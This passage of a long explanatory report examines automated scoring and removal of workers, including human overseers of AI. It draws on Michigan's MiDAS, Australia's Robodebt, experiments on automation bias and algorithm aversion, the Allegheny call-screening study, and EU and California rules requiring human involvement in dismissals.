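Michigan, unlike naviHealth, also reviewed the decisions that people had left unappealed. Claimants had resolved 4,955 fraud findings through appeals, only about 7 percent of the total, and the agency then reversed about 44,100 of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Depending on how many of the appeals succeeded, the share of all findings that proved wrong lies between

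44,100 / 67,739 ≈ 65 percent and (44,100 + 4,955) / 67,739 ≈ 72 percent.

In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of all its cases on appeal, not only those about fraud. But many people accused by MiDAS learned of the finding only after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. The scale of the error became public in December 2016, when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the findings were wrong in 93 percent of a first batch of reviewed cases. The state had been under pressure to review the cases from a lawsuit, a federal review and a congressman, Sander Levin. It finished in August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS made its first findings, the Court of Claims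 gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### Robodebt

Australia used the same kind of averaging on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services had long compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records. Each year compliance officers read the files for the 20,000 or so most suspicious mismatches, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details.

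Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, eliminated most of that work. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The software prompted people to explain a mismatch online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software averaged their earnings over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and billed them for any benefits that the averaged income would have ruled out. The letters left out the compliance division's phone number, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to check in a year.

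By law, a person's benefit depended on what they had actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging his annual income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. To prove he hadn't, he might need payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

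By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online system. Its pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact, so it could have foreseen that most of the debts would result from people not responding.

Several groups of people could have stopped the scheme:

- Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging.
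- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that its rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that it was lawful.
- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears welfare appeals, cancelled individual debts because averaging couldn't prove that a person owed anything. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so the next person to appeal was unlikely to know about them.
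- A law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft of August 2018 that the method was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

The Ombudsman had relied on officials for information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled him, and that another had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It called both officials' conduct corrupt and cleared four other people. An outside reviewer can examine a whole system and still approve a bad rule if the organisation controls what the reviewer sees.

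By December 2016, three months after the full launch, the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts. The government didn't stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to zero, which avoided a ruling on averaging. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. The government conceded the point in the second case.

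The Australian government then repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. These figures don't show how many people owed nothing, because the government cancelled every debt that was based on averaging instead of recalculating each one. Some recipients had probably been overpaid.

Compensation took longer still. Members of a class action shared about A$112 million in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, with the first payments due from October and individually assessed ones from mid-2028. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to SBS, so the average is A$3,800.

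### Case errors and rule errors

When Robodebt's software failed to match an employer's name, it sometimes counted the same earnings twice. This was a case error, a mistake in applying a rule to one person, and a compliance officer could have found it by reading the file. Averaging was a rule error, a flaw in the rule itself, so an officer who checked only whether the software had averaged correctly would have approved the debt.

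| | Case error | Rule error |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Wrong test data for one teacher, which nobody could check | A formula that, the teachers alleged, marked down those with certain kinds of pupils |
| Michigan | Information that arrived after the decision | Spreading a quarter's wages evenly; treating silence as fraud |
| Australia | Earnings counted twice | Spreading earnings evenly over periods of up to a year |

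Michigan's records give a rough idea of how much case-by-case review can miss. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports an interim count in which the agency reversed 6,872 (47.5 percent) of the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement that it reviewed that year. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13 percent. Staff who followed the averaging rule perfectly would therefore still have made most of the wrong findings.

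Many of the remaining errors weren't visible in the file either. In 15 percent of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5 percent the information arrived after the decision. Only 5 percent involved no overpayment at all. A reviewer who phoned the claimant could therefore have corrected several times as many of these errors as one who only reread the file.

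A person can sometimes spot an error in a rule from a single file. Australian tribunal members did so because they asked what the law required, not just whether the department had followed its own method. But they could rule on only one debt at a time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish significant welfare decisions by the tribunal's successor, and that officials set up a system to bring cases with wider legal implications to senior staff. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

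The hypothetical reviewer who lost her login at 95 percent agreement was also removed because of a faulty rule. A supervisor who checks only the arithmetic will confirm her removal. If he reads her disputed answers, he can reinstate her, but any colleagues who lost their logins for the same reason will stay locked out unless he can also get the rule changed, or at least their cases reopened.

### How far the comparison with overseers goes

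Raters on task platforms are in much the same position as Uber's drivers, since the platform controls both their accounts and the evidence. Houston's principals resemble any managers whose own evaluations depend on removing workers with low scores.

However, Smith's ruling depended on the Houston teachers' constitutionally protected interest in keeping a public job, which many overseers of AI lack. A contractor who rates answers for a private company has no such constitutional claim against the company, though other laws may give her rights.

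The benefits cases are less like an overseer's removal, since the people who lost money were not checking anyone's work. The overseers were Michigan's examiners and Australia's compliance officers, and neither government removed them by score. Each redesigned the process so that they no longer handled most decisions, or had to apply the same rule as the software. These cases are therefore evidence of what can happen to the public when overseers can't intervene, but not of how often a score would lead to the wrong overseer being removed.

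MiDAS's 85 percent reversal rate can't be used to estimate how often automated metrics would wrongly flag overseers, because MiDAS flagged people for deliberate fraud but had no way to test for intent. A long series of well-designed seeded test cases does measure whether an overseer catches errors, so the share of flagged overseers who are poor at the job might be much larger than the share of MiDAS's findings that were correct.

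Wrongly removing an overseer can do more damage than wrongly removing a driver. The driver knows what happened and can go to court, as the drivers in Amsterdam did. But if a company removes a caseworker who used to catch an algorithm's mistakes, the claimants she would have helped may never find out that anything has changed.

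## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

An overseer looks for mistakes in an AI system's outputs, and a supervisor who reviews her removal has the similar job of looking for mistakes in the software that scored her. Review protects good overseers only if supervisors reject the score when it is wrong.

Researchers have found that people misuse automated advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion uncritically. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission), or to act on bad advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission). Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the machine is more accurate than they are. A supervisor prone to automation bias would confirm wrongful removals, while one prone to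 algorithm aversion would reinstate overseers who do miss errors.

### Policies that count on a human check

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and papers about risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". These sources rarely cite evidence that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't.

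London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. The usual remedies don't seem to help much. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Letting people change the output may not help either. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* found that this made people more willing to use an algorithm but lowered accuracy.

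Green argues that officials who distrust an algorithm so much that they expect frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. Similarly, a company that expects its supervisors to reverse a third of all removals probably needs a better score more than it needs supervisors. But a technical fault can make even a good score wrong, so someone still needs to catch those errors.

Green's article surveys existing studies and doesn't pool their results into one estimate. Many of those studies, including his own experiments, asked people to forecast somebody's behaviour, which is harder than checking an answer.

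### Forecasting with a risk score

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a June 2018 experiment in which 554 Americans on the task platform MTurk estimated how likely each of 25 defendants was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk model's predictions, but their estimates were, on average, less accurate than those predictions. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

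The researchers ran a larger experiment in March 2019. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 people judge whether borrowers would repay their loans. Each participant made 40 predictions, under one of six conditions. Every prediction earned a score of

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the person broke the terms of release or defaulted, and 0 otherwise. Someone who always answers 50 percent therefore scores 0.75.

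| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who made their own prediction first, then saw the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw the model's prediction and learned the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30 percent every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

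Participants did best when they had to make their own prediction before seeing the model's. Learning the outcomes made their predictions worse, because they began to answer 0 or 100 percent too often. They relied more on the model's better predictions in only one of the experiment's ten combinations of task and presentation that included the model, and relied less on them in three.

I have to be fair to the participants, though: the last row of the table shows how little anyone could do with this task.

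About 32 percent of the defendants broke the terms of their release and 26 percent of the borrowers defaulted, so anyone who answered 30 percent every time would have done about as well as the best group of participants. The model predicted defendants' behaviour from five facts. Participants saw the same five plus race and gender, so they had little extra information to help them correct the model, and a supervisor who sees only an overseer's score has even less.

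The participants also applied the model unevenly. When it predicted a higher risk than people predicted unaided, participants moved half the way towards it for Black defendants but only 12 percent of the way for white ones. Making their own prediction first cut this gap from 38 percentage points to 7. The participants were not judges, and Green and Chen caution that professionals may behave differently. If supervisors behave this way, they could remove one overseer and keep another with the same low score.

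### Clerks who almost never changed the result

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in profile III had no right to the regular employment programmes. A clerk interviewed each person and entered answers to 16 questions. The software took another 8 answers from its records and used a hidden formula to turn all 24 into a profile. Clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it, and they changed fewer than 4 percent of profiles.

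This looks like rubber-stamping, but a low override rate can't prove it. Suppose the software puts a share e of people in the wrong profile and clerks change a share o. Even if every change is right, the clerks catch at most

o / e

of the errors. With o at 4 percent, they could have caught every error if the software was wrong 4 percent of the time, but no more than 40 percent of the errors if it was wrong 10 percent of the time.

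Nobody knows the true value of e. The ministry had set the formula's cut-offs to put about 20, 60 and 20 percent of people in the three profiles, without statistically analysing what those people needed. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the actual shares were 2, 65 and 33 percent. A clerk who saw one person at a time and didn't know the formula could hardly have discovered that the cut-offs came from a quota.

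Some clerks also influenced the software's result by adjusting the answers they entered. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes the interviews as requiring a great deal of discretionary judgement, with no legal rules to guide it. The override rate doesn't count these adjustments. Similarly, a supervisor might quietly correct an overseer's marks to keep her above a threshold. That would save her job, but the score would then look accurate in the company's records.

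### Professionals with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a 2023 experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a generic AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

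Participants followed both systems only a little, and about equally. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The advice still changed whom they chose. Participants without an AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

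Gaudeul and colleagues describe participants' disagreements with the AI as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since most participants would have earned more by always following it. But the many disagreements with the generic AI didn't cancel out its bias. A company therefore can't assume that supervisors who often overrule a score are catching the score's errors.

An important limitation of the experiment is that participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well at an arithmetic task or repaid more money, but earned nothing for avoiding discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment may therefore have tested professionals' ability to correct a bias less than their willingness to do so when their pay depends on something else,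 as it would for many supervisors.

A newer experiment, *No Thoughts, Just AI* (2025), found much stronger reliance on AI advice. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI advice. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time.

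Practice may not make reviewers better at catching errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. A supervisor may use the same scoring software every month for years, but few experiments imitate those conditions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends designs for studying repeated use.

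### Call screeners who caught a faulty score

The best evidence that staff can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call screeners decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate, and since August 2016 software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the software rates a child as very likely to be removed from home, it labels the call a mandatory investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

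The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the software, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced the software.

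Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose score was lower than it should have been, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, since social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

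The screeners took some account of the software. Among calls that met the criteria for a mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58 percent before the software arrived to 71 percent afterwards. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent, so the software changed which families the county investigated.

Screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They sent 66 percent of all calls with a mandatory label for investigation, and 57 percent of calls given that label by mistake. Below the highest scores, the researchers found no clear sign that screeners noticed an overestimate. This matters for removals because a good overseer with a bad score is like a family whose risk score is too high.

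Suppose supervisors treated flagged overseers as the screeners treated labelled calls. If 20 of 100 flagged overseers were good, the supervisors would reinstate 34, made up of about 9 of the good ones (43 percent) and 25 of the poor ones. The company would then make 36 mistakes by removing 11 good overseers and keeping 25 poor ones. Without review, it would make 20 mistakes by removing all the good ones. Review would be worth it only if losing a good overseer was at least about three times as bad as keeping a poor one.

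The comparison is harsh on the screeners, who also had to consider the county's resources and recent investigations, and could rightly close a call with a high score. But it shows that a reviewer has to leave most of the right scores alone, as well as depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones.

### What the screeners could see

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success largely to the information they had. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the scoring software had read a zero. They had also made these decisions before the software existed, so they knew how to interpret the records. The researchers don't know whether staff who had never worked without a score would do as well.

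The screen showed the score but not the data behind it. If it had shown the data, screeners might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. Because the study looked back at past decisions, De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these conditions mattered most.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* suggests a way to find out whether an expert knows something that an algorithm doesn't.

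*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) uses the example of a hospital score for patients with internal bleeding. Two patients with identical records must get the same score, so a doctor who can tell which one is in danger must be using information that isn't in the records. A company could test a supervisor in a similar way, by giving her pairs of overseers with the same agreement score, one careless and one who had flagged real errors. If she can't tell them apart, her review adds nothing to the score.

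The fault in Allegheny caused errors in individual cases, and the correct data were available in another system. Screeners might not have noticed a flaw in the rule itself. Michigan's examiners applied the same faulty rule as their software and made many of the same mistakes.

Human reviewers may miss a machine's errors even when they have good information. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, describes a 2023 study in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became significantly less accurate, even though they had the images in front of them.

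De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a person can in principle find the right answer, from forecasting, where some uncertainty always remains. Most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, while most studies of algorithm aversion concern forecasting. Deciding whether an overseer's disputed answers were right is closer to diagnosis, so a supervisor is more likely to trust the software too much than too little.

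### Who gets the blame

Supervisors may also follow a score they suspect is wrong. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

In a 2023 working paper, the economist Alex Albright found evidence of a related motive among bail judges in Kentucky. She compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail. The recommendation made judges more lenient, beyond the effect of the risk score. Albright's explanation is that judges can blame the recommendation for mistakes, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a violent crime. Her results fit that explanation but can't prove it, because they don't show why judges made their decisions.

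Judges don't always accept this cover. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky's judges overrode the assessment of low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when they were Black. That study used observational data, as did much of the early research on judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what its authors call the first field experiment to randomize which cases reached a judge with a risk score.

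Blame probably has a worse effect on removals. If a supervisor overrules the recommendation and reinstates a poor overseer, the errors that the overseer then misses may come to light, with the supervisor's name on the decision. If she confirms the removal of a good overseer, nobody sees the errors that the overseer would have caught, and she can say that she followed the recommendation.

Reviewers can also be punished for following the machine. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers should have checked the match, but senior officials had chosen a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green worries that a human check lets the people who choose a system blame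 those who have to work with it.

### What a reviewer should answer for

Whether accountability makes people more careful depends on what they have to account for. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with a simulated flight task in which an automated aid sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer of the events the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong directions. Having to account for their response time or for a separate tracking task did not have the same benefit.

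The study is old, and a simulated cockpit is very different from a personnel review. Still, its result suggests that a company shouldn't judge supervisors by how quickly they clear removals. Judging them by how often they agree with the software would be worse, because it would put them under the same pressure as the overseers they review.

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a probability p that a flagged overseer is good. She puts a value v on keeping a good overseer, expects blame m if she reinstates a poor one, and loses b from her own score whenever she disagrees with the software. She will reinstate the overseer if

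p·v > (1 − p)·m + b, which means p > (b + m) / (v + m).

If v and m are both 10 and nobody scores the supervisor on agreement, she reinstates anyone she thinks is more likely good than poor. If the penalty for disagreeing is 5, she has to be more than 75 percent sure that the person is good. If the penalty is 10, she will never reinstate anyone, however strong the evidence. Adding a second supervisor to check the first doesn't help if the company scores both on agreement.

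Houston's principals had a similar incentive, since the district judged them partly on how few low-scoring teachers they kept. EDPS guidance asks organisations to give overseers stable, healthy and fair working conditions, and supervisors who review removals need the same conditions.

### Conditions under which review has worked

Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer is able to detect them, and whether she can act effectively on what she finds. For Allegheny's screeners, all three conditions held for many of the scores that were too low. To be in the same position, a supervisor reviewing an overseer's removal would need the disputed answers, the material the overseer had worked from, experience of the overseer's job, enough time to read the file, and the power to stop the removal.

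The order in which a supervisor sees the evidence may also matter. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who decided before seeing the algorithm's prediction were more accurate and treated defendants less unevenly. The gain in accuracy was small, but the change is easy to make. A company could show a supervisor the disputed answers, ask her to record which ones the overseer got right, and only then reveal the score and the software's recommendation.

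None of this guarantees that a particular supervisor will catch errors. Green proposes that government agencies show evidence that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it, and Walter (2023) likewise argues for using human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm. The Allegheny fault provided such evidence by accident, but a company could produce it deliberately by adding test files to a supervisor's queue, some on good overseers with falsely low scores and some on poor overseers with correctly low scores.

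Suppose a reviewer reinstates 80 percent of the good overseers in a test and 10 percent of the poor ones. If she did as well on 100 real removals, of which 20 were mistaken, she would reinstate 16 good overseers and 8 poor ones. Four good overseers would stay removed, so the company would make 12 mistakes instead of 20.

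## What the law requires before an automated removal

The main laws on automated dismissal require a person to take part. They differ on whom they cover, whether that person must make the decision or only confirm it, what evidence that person must use, and whether they protect overseers who disagree with a machine. They don't require companies to test their supervisors with planted files.

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Two newer EU laws are narrower. The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) covers people who work through apps and websites, and the AI Act regulates AI systems. California's SB 947 covers employees in that state. Convention 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, covers platform workers in countries that ratify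 it.

| | Whom it covers | What a person must do | Evidence that person must use | Overseers it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Employees and contractors alike | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Not specified | Data protection officers only (Article 38) |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work in the EU through a digital platform | Decide | Not specified | Staff who check the platform's management software |
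| SB 947 | Employees in California | Confirm the decision, if it rests mainly on a score | The data behind the score, or other evidence | None by name |
| Convention 193 | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Be involved in a review, if the worker asks for one | Not specified | None by name |
| AI Act | People whose employer manages them with high-risk AI | Be able to override the system | Not specified | People who report breaches of the Act |

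### Uber's ratings and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. Losing an account that provides someone's income is serious enough. The right doesn't depend on an employment contract, and it can cover people outside Europe if a company's European establishment handles their data, so a self-employed rater in Nairobi could invoke it against a platform run from Dublin.

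In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber's automated removal of drivers with low ratings and fined the company €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated it if they stayed low. The software also temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud. The French regulator CNIL, which received the drivers' complaint, attributes the breach to "the complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

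Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. Its spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Three earlier Dutch fines were also unresolved when Rijo (2026) wrote *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, so a final ruling may take a while.

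The drivers who lost their accounts permanently are the nearest public parallel to an overseer whom software removes for a low score. But the regulator found that nobody had intervened, so it didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough. The Amsterdam judges who called Uber's review team symbolic came closer to that question. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A manager who approves forty dismissals without opening a file would fail that test, though the guidelines don't bind courts.

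A score may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a manager signs the final decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, scored her. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

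Suppose an AI company buys scores for its raters from a vendor and removes nearly everyone who scores below 96 percent. By the same reasoning, the vendor's score could count as the automated decision even if a manager signs every removal. This reasoning is less certain to apply when one company both calculates the score and signs the removals, because the court's case involved two organisations.

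Article 22 also makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR can therefore permit automatic removal with a later appeal. But a company that could easily have had a manager decide would struggle to show that automation was necessary.

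### A human decision on platforms

Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The article makes no exception for consent, a contract or an emergency, so a platform couldn't let its software suspend a rater overnight and have a manager look at the case in the morning.

A digital labour platform is a business that provides a service at least partly online, at a customer's request, and organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of it. It must also use automated systems to monitor workers or to make or support decisions about them. Raters in Lisbon who take tasks from such a platform fit well within the directive's scope, even if they are self-employed or an intermediary hired them. The directive applies only to people who work in the EU, wherever the platform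 is based, so it would not protect the Nairobi rater who could invoke the GDPR.

Most caseworkers and company safety staff are outside it too, since their employers aren't platforms. A moderator in a contractor's office is harder to classify. The contractor might meet every part of the definition of a platform if it supplies moderation online and manages its staff with software, but courts would have to decide.

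The directive is less demanding about how the human decides. People who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 10(5) doesn't repeat those requirements for whoever ends an account, or list anything that person must read. A manager who only clicks "approve" has arguably made the decision, though a court could well disagree, given how European judges and regulators have treated token review under the GDPR.

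A platform must tell workers, by their first working day, the main factors its decision-making software uses, their relative importance, and the grounds for closing an account. The hypothetical reviewer whose login was disabled would have known from the start that she could lose her job for disagreeing with the majority. Knowing this would help her prepare an appeal, but it might also discourage her from disagreeing.

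If a platform removes her, Article 11 requires it to give her written reasons by the day the removal takes effect, and access to a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss them. She can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. No such deadline applied to the Outlier worker who waited three months for an account to reopen. Article 11 is titled "Human review", but it does not explicitly require a person to carry out the review.

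If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, including changing or abandoning the software if appropriate. Those steps could fix a faulty rule for everyone it affects, but the platform has these duties only if the decision infringed a right, and a score calculated correctly under a badly chosen rule may not infringe any.

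Two other provisions make these duties easier to enforce. Courts can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, the kind of evidence Houston's teachers needed and couldn't get. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit, €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

### Four countries out of 27

EU governments had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

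Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. They want the European Commission to open proceedings promptly. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Court of Justice can fine late governments, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a whistleblower directive.

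Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas to show why the delay matters. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and isn't specific to people who check AI, but it suggests that wrongful deactivation is common enough to need a remedy.

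Until Germany implements the directive in national law, a rater there can't sue a private platform directly for breaking Article 10(5). German courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and she still has her rights under the GDPR, which needs no national law to take effect.

### What California changed before it passed SB 947

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on the same subject on October 13, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. The National Law Review quotes Newsom's objections to "overly broad restrictions" and to notice requirements that would have applied to "even the most innocuous tools".

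The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again with SB 947, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties, as Xinhua reported in *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law takes effect on July 1, 2027.

California's SB 947 bans employers from relying *solely* on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision, according to the final text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. An employer that treats the system's score as only one consideration among several doesn't need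 this corroboration, although it may have to prove in court that it used the score that way.

The person who corroborates may use other evidence or the "data that was collected or used to produce" the score. In the invented case, a manager could just recount the reviewer's disagreements with the majority and confirm the dismissal. A court might reply that he had corroborated only the score, not the decision to dismiss her, but the wording gives employers a good argument that a recount is enough.

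An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this by requiring a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, but lawmakers struck out those words. Senator Jerry McNerney's office had promised "independent verification" when he introduced the bill (*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*).

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that someone will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. This is prudent, but the law lists these only as examples of what supporting information may include.

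Under SB 947, an employer may not dismiss a reviewer over a score that her manager finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, so a conscientious manager can still save the reviewer's job. But nothing requires the manager to read her disputed answers.

Lawmakers also dropped a ban on using predictions of workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions to make employment decisions. The ban might have stopped an employer from removing an overseer because a model predicted that she would object too often. It probably wouldn't have affected naviHealth's targets, because those relied on predictions about patients.

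### Employees, contractors and a $500 penalty

Until the last amendments, SB 947 protected "workers", defined as employees and independent contractors, and covered account deactivation as well as dismissal. The final version protects "employees" and omits deactivation from the main rules. These changes may exclude the contract raters whom software is most likely to remove.

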